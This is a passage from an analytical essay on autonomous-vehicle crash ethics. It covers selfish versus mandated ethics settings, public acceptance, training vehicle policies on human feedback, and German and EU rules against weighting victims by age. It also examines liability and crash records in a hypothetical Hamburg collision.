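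At x = 0.95, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10% risk of death. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be legally acceptable, but leave each legal system to decide how much selfishness to allow. They expect selfish owners to pay higher insurance premiums. They also suggest that the knob could make people more willing to accept autonomous vehicles, but offer no survey evidence.

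Before describing any crash rule, Takaguchi and colleagues asked survey participants whether they were likely to buy a driverless car, and 74% in Britain and 82% in Japan said they were. When one rule applied to all cars, those figures fell to 47% and 60%, even under the most popular rule. They conclude that offering a choice of settings would sell the most cars.

The survey doesn't fully support that conclusion, because participants said which setting they would choose if they bought a car, but not how likely they were to buy a car that offered a choice. The best available estimate of that demand is the share who were likely to buy under at least one of the three compulsory rules, about 77% in Britain and 79% in Japan. But these participants were imagining roads where every car followed the same rule. Someone willing to buy a car that saves pedestrians when all other cars do the same may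 be less willing if other buyers can choose egoism. Reading about fatal crashes may also have caused part of the fall in willingness to buy after participants' first answer.

### Why selfish settings can hurt everyone

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue for one compulsory ethics setting. Pan's *Autonomous cars* (2022) summarizes their example, in which three people travel in two cars and each person is equally likely to be in either. If the people in one car must die, a rule that minimizes deaths sacrifices the car with one person. Selfish settings kill one or two people with equal probability, or 1.5 on average. Each person's risk of dying in such a crash is therefore one in three under the rule that minimizes deaths and one in two under selfish settings.

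A version with pedestrians shows why individual owners would still choose the worse outcome. In this invented example, households A and B each have six members, one who rides in the household's car and five who walk. Each car meets the other household's walkers once and must kill either all five of them or its own passenger.

| | B's car minimizes deaths | B's car protects its passenger |
|---|---|---|
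| **A's car minimizes deaths** | A loses 1, B loses 1 | A loses 6, B loses 0 |
| **A's car protects its passenger** | A loses 0, B loses 6 | A loses 5, B loses 5 |

A loses one person fewer by protecting its passenger, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore choose protection and lose five people each, when they would have lost only one each if neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A compulsory setting helps because it prevents both from choosing protection.

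The table assumes that each household cares only about its own members, that both face equal risks in the car and on foot, that every outcome is certain, and that they can't make a binding agreement. It also assumes that they will use the cars under any rule. Relaxing these assumptions changes the result:

- If A counts a death in B's household as more than a fifth as bad as one of its own, A prefers the car that minimizes deaths. On Contissa and colleagues' dial, the equivalent is any x below about 0.83.
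- If each car endangers one walker instead of five, both households lose one person under either common rule, so selfishness costs them nothing overall.
- If A's members never walk, A loses nobody when both cars protect their passengers. A then has no selfish reason to support a compulsory rule.

The German answers suggest that many people care enough about strangers to escape the trap when five or more lives are at stake. The assumption that everyone would use the cars anyway is more doubtful. Suppose a country has 1,000 road deaths a year when humans do all the driving, and autonomous vehicles prevent 90% of the deaths in the driving they take over. If people acted on the British intentions and 74% of driving were automated, 334 people would die each year. If a compulsory rule cut that share to 47%, 577 would die. Only 47 of those deaths would involve autonomous vehicles, so even a crash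 rule that prevented all of them could not make up for the 243 extra deaths.

The calculation generously treats survey answers as purchases, but it shows that a small loss of buyers would cancel out the benefit of a better crash rule. Takaguchi and colleagues therefore suggest allowing a choice of rule at first and imposing a single one after most human-driven cars have gone. *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* proposes another compromise, mandated default settings, which could work well if most owners never changed them. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues for having no ethics settings, whether personal or compulsory, although a car without a setting will still hit someone in an unavoidable crash.

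Robotaxi passengers don't own the car, and the operator would choose one ethical rule for its whole fleet. A passenger who disliked that rule could only take another company's taxi.

### Whether publicity about dilemmas puts people off

Furey and Hill (2020) argue in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars* that researchers themselves caused much of buyers' hesitation. In their view, the Moral Machine made rare dilemmas more prominent than the human errors that cause most crashes, and led people to believe that they must choose between a moral car and one that protects their family. They say this hesitation leads to deaths in crashes that automation would have prevented.

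Most people think a parent may refuse to divert a trolley onto their own four children to save five strangers. Furey and Hill infer that ordinary morality permits some partiality toward family, so a car that protects its passengers may be moral after all. In another of their examples, a car that simply saved the most lives would punish a careful driver by steering into a motorist wearing a seat belt instead of one who wasn't, because the first is more likely to survive.

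As evidence that publicity had an effect, they point out that attention to the ethics of self-driving cars rose sharply around 2016, when the website opened, and that the website was the top search result on the subject. This shows that many people saw the dilemmas, but not that seeing them made anyone less willing to buy a self-driving car. The drop in Takaguchi and colleagues' survey after participants read about crash rules fits the theory, but those participants were also losing their choice of rule, which may explain the drop.

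The timing counts against them, because Bonnefon and colleagues found the gap between approving and buying in 2015, before the Moral Machine existed. Participants in their third survey rated the sacrifice as moral, at roughly 60 out of 100, while imagining a relative in the car, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that people's purchases match their moral views. In 2021, long after the website had spread around the world, 74% of the British sample said they would probably buy a driverless car, though they had just read that such cars would prevent at least 90% of accidents.

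Researchers could easily test Furey and Hill's claim by showing each person, at random, a set of dilemmas, a summary of ordinary crash causes, or an unrelated article, and then offering everyone a free robotaxi ride.

### Trust, crash figures and particular collisions

Americans' distrust of self-driving vehicles extends well beyond dilemmas. In early 2025 the American Automobile Association reported that 13% of US drivers would trust a self-driving vehicle enough to ride in it, up from 9% a year earlier. About six in ten were afraid to ride in one. These figures differ from the British and Japanese ones partly because Takaguchi and colleagues asked people to imagine a car ten years in the future that was already known to be safer.

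Crash records suggest that driverless cars are safer than the public fears. Waymo's own researchers compared the company's first 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. Deaths are harder to compare because they are much rarer than injuries, and these figures don't show how the cars choose between victims.

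A single collision can outweigh such averages. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, partly because officials said the company had misrepresented what happened. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

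In October 2025 a Waymo car killed KitKat, a cat that lived in a San Francisco corner shop. Neighbours built a shrine, and a city supervisor called for giving local voters a say over driverless cars. Neither this collision nor the Cruise one was a traffic dilemma. A survey about swerving would not have predicted people's anger at what the Cruise car did after the impact, what the company told officials, or the loss of an animal they knew.

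### Does human feedback make people more willing?

The case for training vehicles on public judgments depends partly on public acceptance. The Moral Machine's designers argued that citizens would reject a car whose choices offended them, and it seems to follow that they would be more willing to accept a car trained on their judgments. No published experiment appears to have tested this. Participants in the surveys above rated a finished rule, such as "save the most", but weren't told that the car had learned it from people, so the results can't show whether the rule's origin matters.

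Training on human feedback may not make people more willing to accept these vehicles. Participants in Bonnefon and colleagues' research were reluctant to buy the car they had judged most moral, so even a reward model that captured those judgments perfectly would produce a car that many of them wouldn't want. Training on purchase preferences instead would produce a car that protects its passengers, which pedestrians might resent.

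A proper test would keep the car's behaviour the same and vary only what people are told about its origin. Every participant would watch the same car handle the same ordinary drives and the same unavoidable crash. Researchers would randomly assign participants to be told that the car had learned from a representative panel of the public, that it had learned from two students, that engineers had written its rules, or nothing. Half of each group would answer as passengers and half as pedestrians. Adding a second version of the car with a different crash rule would show whether people care more about the rule or its source.

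If about half of people would ride in the car without any explanation, detecting a rise of five percentage points would require roughly 1,560 people in each group, and detecting a rise of ten points would require fewer than 400. The researchers should describe the sources of the policies truthfully, so they would need to train one policy on a panel's judgments and write another that behaves the same way in the test scenes.

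What people say they would do would still be weak evidence, so a robotaxi company could offer real rides with the different explanations and count who accepts. It could also ask the same people again after they read that the car had killed someone. Telling them that the public chose the rule might reassure them, or it might sound like an excuse.

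## What the law allows a vehicle to learn and who answers for its choice

Raters can teach a vehicle preferences that the law forbids it to act on. Germany has unusually explicit rules about this, which come from an Ethics Commission that the transport minister appointed in 2016. Its 14 members included a former constitutional judge, a bishop, philosophers, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Its report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules, and in 2021 parliament wrote the core of two of them into the Road Traffic Act.

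### The German rules on unavoidable harm

The commission wanted manufacturers to prevent dilemmas, for example by making vehicles drive defensively and keeping them out of places they can't handle. For the emergencies that remain, rule 7 puts human life first and requires a vehicle to accept damage to animals or property if that prevents an injury to a person.

Rule 9, which covers choices between people, strictly prohibits "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)". It also forbids anyone to "offset victims against one another", but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Under the rule, people who help create the risk "must not sacrifice non-involved parties".

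Rule 8 raises a more basic problem for RLHF. The commission held that nobody can program a choice between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question, and that a technical system cannot replace or anticipate the decision of a responsible driver. In Germany, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court looking back at the emergency may find the driver not culpable. The commission thought it would be hard to turn such verdicts into general instructions for the future. Training a reward model on judgments about whom to hit is an attempt to do something very similar.

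The commission's rules are advice, but section 1e of the Road Traffic Act is binding. The enacted text, as quoted by Sesing (2021), requires an autonomous vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm to one legally protected interest or another is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of each and give human life the highest priority. If danger to one person or another is unavoidable, the system must not give either further weight based on personal characteristics ("keine weitere Gewichtung anhand persönlicher Merkmale").

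The German federal government gave its reasons for the rule in the original bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021). The bill listed the same examples of personal characteristics as rule 9 and tied its own rule to the constitutional guarantees of human dignity and the right to life. The government kept the rule general because any list of particular dilemmas would have left gaps.

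These sections still governed autonomous vehicles in May 2026, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a review by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages). The licensing authority had told the service in April that no vehicle in Germany yet held the operating permit the law requires, so the courts have had little chance to interpret section 1e.

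### Which learned preferences are lawful

| Learned preference | Ethics Commission | Section 1e | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human over animal | Required | Required when a human life is at stake | Permitted |
| More lives over fewer | May be justifiable, but no offsetting of victims | Requires harm reduction, without mentioning numbers | Disputed |
| Young over old | Prohibited | Prohibited | Barred |
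| Passenger over pedestrian | No sacrifice of non-involved people | Not mentioned | Disputed, but barred under European type approval |

A reward model would not reliably put humans before animals. In Bradley-Terry scores fitted to the Moral Machine answers, being human scores about 1.3, being in the larger group about 1.1 and crossing legally about 0.7. In a simple model that adds these scores, four dogs crossing on green would outscore one person crossing on red by 1.8 to 1.3. To comply with German law, a developer would have to give humans priority through a fixed rule that the learned scores can't override.

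Whether a vehicle may consider the number of lives at stake is a harder question. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state may not use the innocent people on board as a means of saving others. On a strict reading, this would also rule out a law that lets a vehicle swerve away from five people into one. But section 1e requires vehicles to reduce harm, and a general rule that everyone knows in advance could lower everyone's risk. This argument for counting lives is more convincing if the vehicle is already skidding toward all six people than if the one person was safe on the pavement until the vehicle turned.

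Age is the clearest case. Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist on the commission, gave the same answer when Just Auto asked him about a child and an older person, although survey results conflict on whether the public wants impartiality on age. But a developer can't simply delete age from the data, because German traffic regulations require drivers to slow down and be ready to brake around children and older people, and section 1e requires autonomous vehicles to follow the traffic rules. A vehicle must therefore detect a child in ordinary driving, then disregard the child's age once it can't avoid endangering someone.

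Injury estimates can also make a vehicle's choice depend on age. Suppose a slow collision would kill an 80-year-old with a probability of 20% and a 20-year-old with a probability of 5%. A policy that minimizes expected deaths would hit the 20-year-old. The manufacturer could call this harm reduction, while the young person's family could call it weighting by physical constitution, and the wording of section 1e doesn't settle which is correct. A cautious developer would use one injury formula for everyone, as Li and Okhrin did.

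Exempting learned preferences from the ban would defeat its purpose. A manufacturer might still argue for the exemption, because Section 1e forbids a system to "provide for" weighting by personal characteristics, and nobody designed in a weighting that the policy picked up from raters. Under the Bundesregierung's bill, the manufacturer must also make a binding declaration that the vehicle meets the technical requirements, which it can hardly do honestly without checking for such a weighting. It could swap the ages of the people in thousands of test scenarios and see whether the policy's choices change.

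Section 1e may allow a vehicle to favour its passengers, because being a passenger is a position and not obviously a personal characteristic. Rule 9 protects a bystander on the pavement from this, but it is less clear whether it protects a cyclist or another driver, because they also take part in traffic. The European type-approval rules for driverless vehicles, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, are stricter. They repeat the ban on weighting by personal characteristics and add that a vehicle may not prioritise protecting the people inside it over protecting those outside. That would prevent an owner from choosing a setting that favours the passengers. In May 2026, however, this approval was available only for small series of up to 1,500 vehicles.

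### Advice and law elsewhere

Jean-François Bonnefon, who had helped create the Moral Machine, chaired a group of experts advising the European Commission. The group's report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), treats a dilemma as an extreme case of ordinary risk management, partly because it is hard to say exactly when one becomes the other. The experts doubt that a vehicle may legally or ethically actively choose a particular person to hit. They consider its behaviour in a dilemma acceptable by default if it followed sound principles throughout the events leading to the crash and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented it.

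This gives little support to a reward model trained on comparisons of victims, but more to one trained on how vehicles should share out everyday risk. The experts would allow vehicles to give cyclists extra protection to correct existing inequalities, as long as total harm to other groups doesn't rise above its current level. Moving out to overtake a cyclist could fail that condition. In the earlier example, it reduced total serious injuries but increased those among people in cars sixfold. If drivers today usually squeeze past, moving out would be allowed only if the vehicles made up for those injuries elsewhere.

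The experts' recommendations are not binding. They also do not settle whether a vehicle should go left or right if it still has to choose after doing everything correctly. The type-approval regulation limits the reasons for that choice but does not determine it.

In China, a manufacturer needs approval from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology before a mass-produced autonomous vehicle may use public roads, and local governments add their own rules. Chen and Liu (2025), in *Innovation and Balance of Legal Regulation and Ethical Governance in Autonomous Driving*, report that there is no consensus on how such a vehicle should choose between lives. In July 2025, China's science ministry asked developers to put people and safety first, but its guidance is advisory.

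Chen and Liu argue that an operator owes its passengers a duty of care that it doesn't owe to pedestrians. But they conclude that an operator that can't save both groups is not negligent when the passengers die. They seem to overstate the contrast, since ordinary traffic law also requires drivers to take care around pedestrians.

Chen and Liu also want humans to remain the ultimate decision-makers, and they compare the stakes to a death sentence, which in China requires an additional review. Nobody can hold a review in the half-second before a crash, so their demand makes sense only if the decision-makers are the people who approve the policy beforehand. Chen and Liu do say that companies must program the response in advance and disclose it to regulators and users.

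Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has no rule about whom a vehicle should hit. The government must publish safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but this standard is hard to apply to a dilemma because such drivers would disagree about what to do. The Act is clearer about responsibility. An "authorised self-driving entity", such as the manufacturer or software developer, answers for how the vehicle drives, and the person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for most driving offences while the vehicle drives itself. The government planned to allow passenger pilots from spring 2026 and to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

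### One crash and six parties

In a hypothetical case set in Hamburg in 2028, a 20-year-old man steps off the kerb too close to a driverless taxi for it to stop. The taxi swerves and kills a 75-year-old woman waiting on a traffic island. The taxi's policy was trained on the answers of 500 raters, most of whom preferred to save the young.

| Party | Part in the crash | What the woman's family would have to prove |
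|---|---|---|
| Raters | Compared outcomes | No realistic claim, since they had no control over the taxi and owed her no duty |
| Software developer | Chose the questions and trained the policy | A defect in the software that caused her death |
| Manufacturer | Built the taxi and declared that it met the law | A defect in the vehicle that caused her death |
| Operator | Kept the taxi and ran the service | That the operation of the taxi caused her death |
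| Technical supervisor | Could switch off the system or release manoeuvres | A negligent breach of the supervisor's duties |
| Approving authority | Issued the permit | A culpable breach of an official duty owed to her |

Her family can get compensation without finding out why the taxi swerved. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages explain that the keeper of a vehicle in Germany is liable for harm that its operation causes, even if the keeper is not at fault. The only general defence is force majeure, which doesn't normally include software faults. The family can claim directly from the operator's insurer, and the limit for personal injury in automated driving is €10 million, twice the usual limit.

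The technical supervisor is unlikely to be liable. German law requires a natural person in this role but doesn't require that person to watch the vehicle constantly, and the supervisor could not have reacted in time. Liability would be more likely if the taxi had been reporting a steering fault for ten minutes.

The reasons for the swerve matter when the insurer tries to recover its money from the manufacturer. The research service reports that such claims often fail because software is complex and insurers have limited access to its data. The reasons also matter to a prosecutor, the licensing authority, and a family that wants an explanation as well as a payment. The Ethics Commission expected responsibility to shift from drivers to manufacturers, operators and the public bodies that make the relevant decisions.

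### Proving a defect in a learned choice

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will make it easier to claim against the manufacturer and the developer. It explicitly treats software as a product, which had been disputed for years. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it into national law, and it applies to products put on the market after that date. In May 2026 the German version was still a ministry draft.

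A claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link. But once the claim looks plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and it will presume a defect if the company refuses. It will also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

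A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. What people prefer in a survey is not the same as what they are entitled to expect, and section 1e forbids weighting by age. Both points would count against the taxi's manufacturer if it cited the Moral Machine to argue that the taxi did what people expect.

The woman's lawyers would argue that the breach of section 1e triggers the presumption of a defect. The manufacturer could reply that this part of section 1e protects equality, not safety, because someone would have been hit anyway. Her lawyers' argument seems stronger, because the rule is one of the technical requirements for accident avoidance, but a court would have to decide.

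The causal link could still be missing. Experts can't find a preference for the young by inspecting a learned policy, so they would have to replay the crash. Suppose they run it 1,000 times with slight variations in the sensor data, and the taxi swerves in 900 runs. When they give both people the same age, it swerves in 600. Age then accounts for about 300 of the 900 swerves. The family has shown that age affects the policy's choices, but the taxi would probably have killed the woman anyway. If it had swerved in only 100 of the runs with equal ages, age would account for about 800 of the 900 swerves, and the causal link would be likely.

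For this test to work, experts would have to change every clue to a person's age consistently, including height and gait. They would also need the exact version of the software that was driving the taxi.

### Records that would help

| Record | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| The raters' questions, permitted answers and responses, and any responses the developer removed | Whether the preference for the young came from the raters |
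| Each version of the reward model and policy, with its training settings | Which software drove the taxi, and whether an update changed its behaviour |
| Tests with the ages swapped | Whether the manufacturer knew, or could have known, before the crash |
| A crash log with the people detected, the estimated risks and the score of each action | What the software compared and rejected |

German law covers only part of this. The federal government's bill requires the keeper to store 13 kinds of data in an accident, a near miss or an unplanned swerve. The data include the software version, speed, acceleration, and any commands or information sent from outside, which would help to trace a false message from another car. The list doesn't explicitly include the people the vehicle detected or the actions it rejected, and it doesn't cover rater data at all. Investigators might therefore be able to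 show that the taxi swerved but not what it was choosing between.

One case shows how much a crash log can matter. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in Florida. The driver was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, and had bent down to look for his phone. The car ran through a junction and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked vehicle. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million. Tesla had said it could not find key data from the crash, but an expert for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer.

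The case did not involve a moral choice between victims, and a human was supposed to be supervising the car. But if recovering ordinary crash data took years and an outside expert, a family would find it much harder to reconstruct a reward model that the developer had since deleted.

Keeping everything also raises privacy problems. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages note a conflict between storing crash data and European data-protection law, and raters may not want a company to keep their views on whom a vehicle should kill. A developer could store the raters' answers under pseudonyms, with only broad information about age and background.

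Records can also prevent later crashes. The Ethics Commission proposed an independent public agency to learn from accidents, and Bonnefon and colleagues recommend sharing data on dilemmas with safety agencies, as the aviation industry does with its incidents. Bonnefon and colleagues define accountability as a duty to explain what happened and one's own part in it. A company has not fulfilled that duty if it can report only that its network gave swerving the highest score.

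### Does consulting the public make a policy legitimate?

Everyone who uses a road bears some of the risk from autonomous vehicles, which is a good reason to give the public a say in how the vehicles behave. Bonnefon and colleagues call for inclusive deliberation about dilemmas. Rhim, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *A Deeper Look at Autonomous Vehicle Ethics*, write that engineers, policymakers and ethicists have mostly developed these vehicles without input from future users. They also warn that policies will be hard to change once the vehicles are part of daily life, so it makes sense to hear objections early.

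The opposing worry is that consultation spreads the blame among so many people that nobody is held responsible. If 500 raters chose the taxi's preferences, each had only a small part in the choice, none saw the finished policy, and none will have to face the woman's family. The manufacturer can then say that the public decided, though the woman may never have been asked. Section 1e protects her even if most people wanted to save the young. Rhim and colleagues note that preferences based on personal features violate rule 9. They also reject the assumption that vehicles can learn acceptable behaviour from existing data, because there have been too few crashes and the public debate isn't finished.

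Supporters of consultation can answer that asking people for their views doesn't release anyone from liability. If a city consults its residents about a bridge and the bridge collapses, the city can't blame the residents. Likewise, the operator and manufacturer of the Hamburg taxi would have the same duties if they had never consulted anyone. The danger is therefore more moral and political than legal. A company may feel less responsible for a rule it can attribute to the public, and the public may be slower to blame the company.

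Germany's process for making its own rule suggests that a survey isn't essential. The Ethics Commission met in five plenary sessions and heard outside experts, and an elected parliament then voted on the law. Few citizens took part directly, but they can vote out the politicians who did, a form of control they don't have over a reward model. The process also had weaknesses, since two of the commission's members worked for carmakers that the rules would affect.

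Consultation seems most useful where the law leaves a choice, such as whether to count lives or how much room to give a cyclist when that means moving closer to oncoming traffic. Consultation can't make it acceptable to sacrifice people because they are old. Even where the law leaves a choice, a named person or body should decide how to use the responses, publish the reasons and remain answerable for the result. A manufacturer that did this would have to disclose which of the raters' preferences it kept and which it removed, and defend both decisions as its own.
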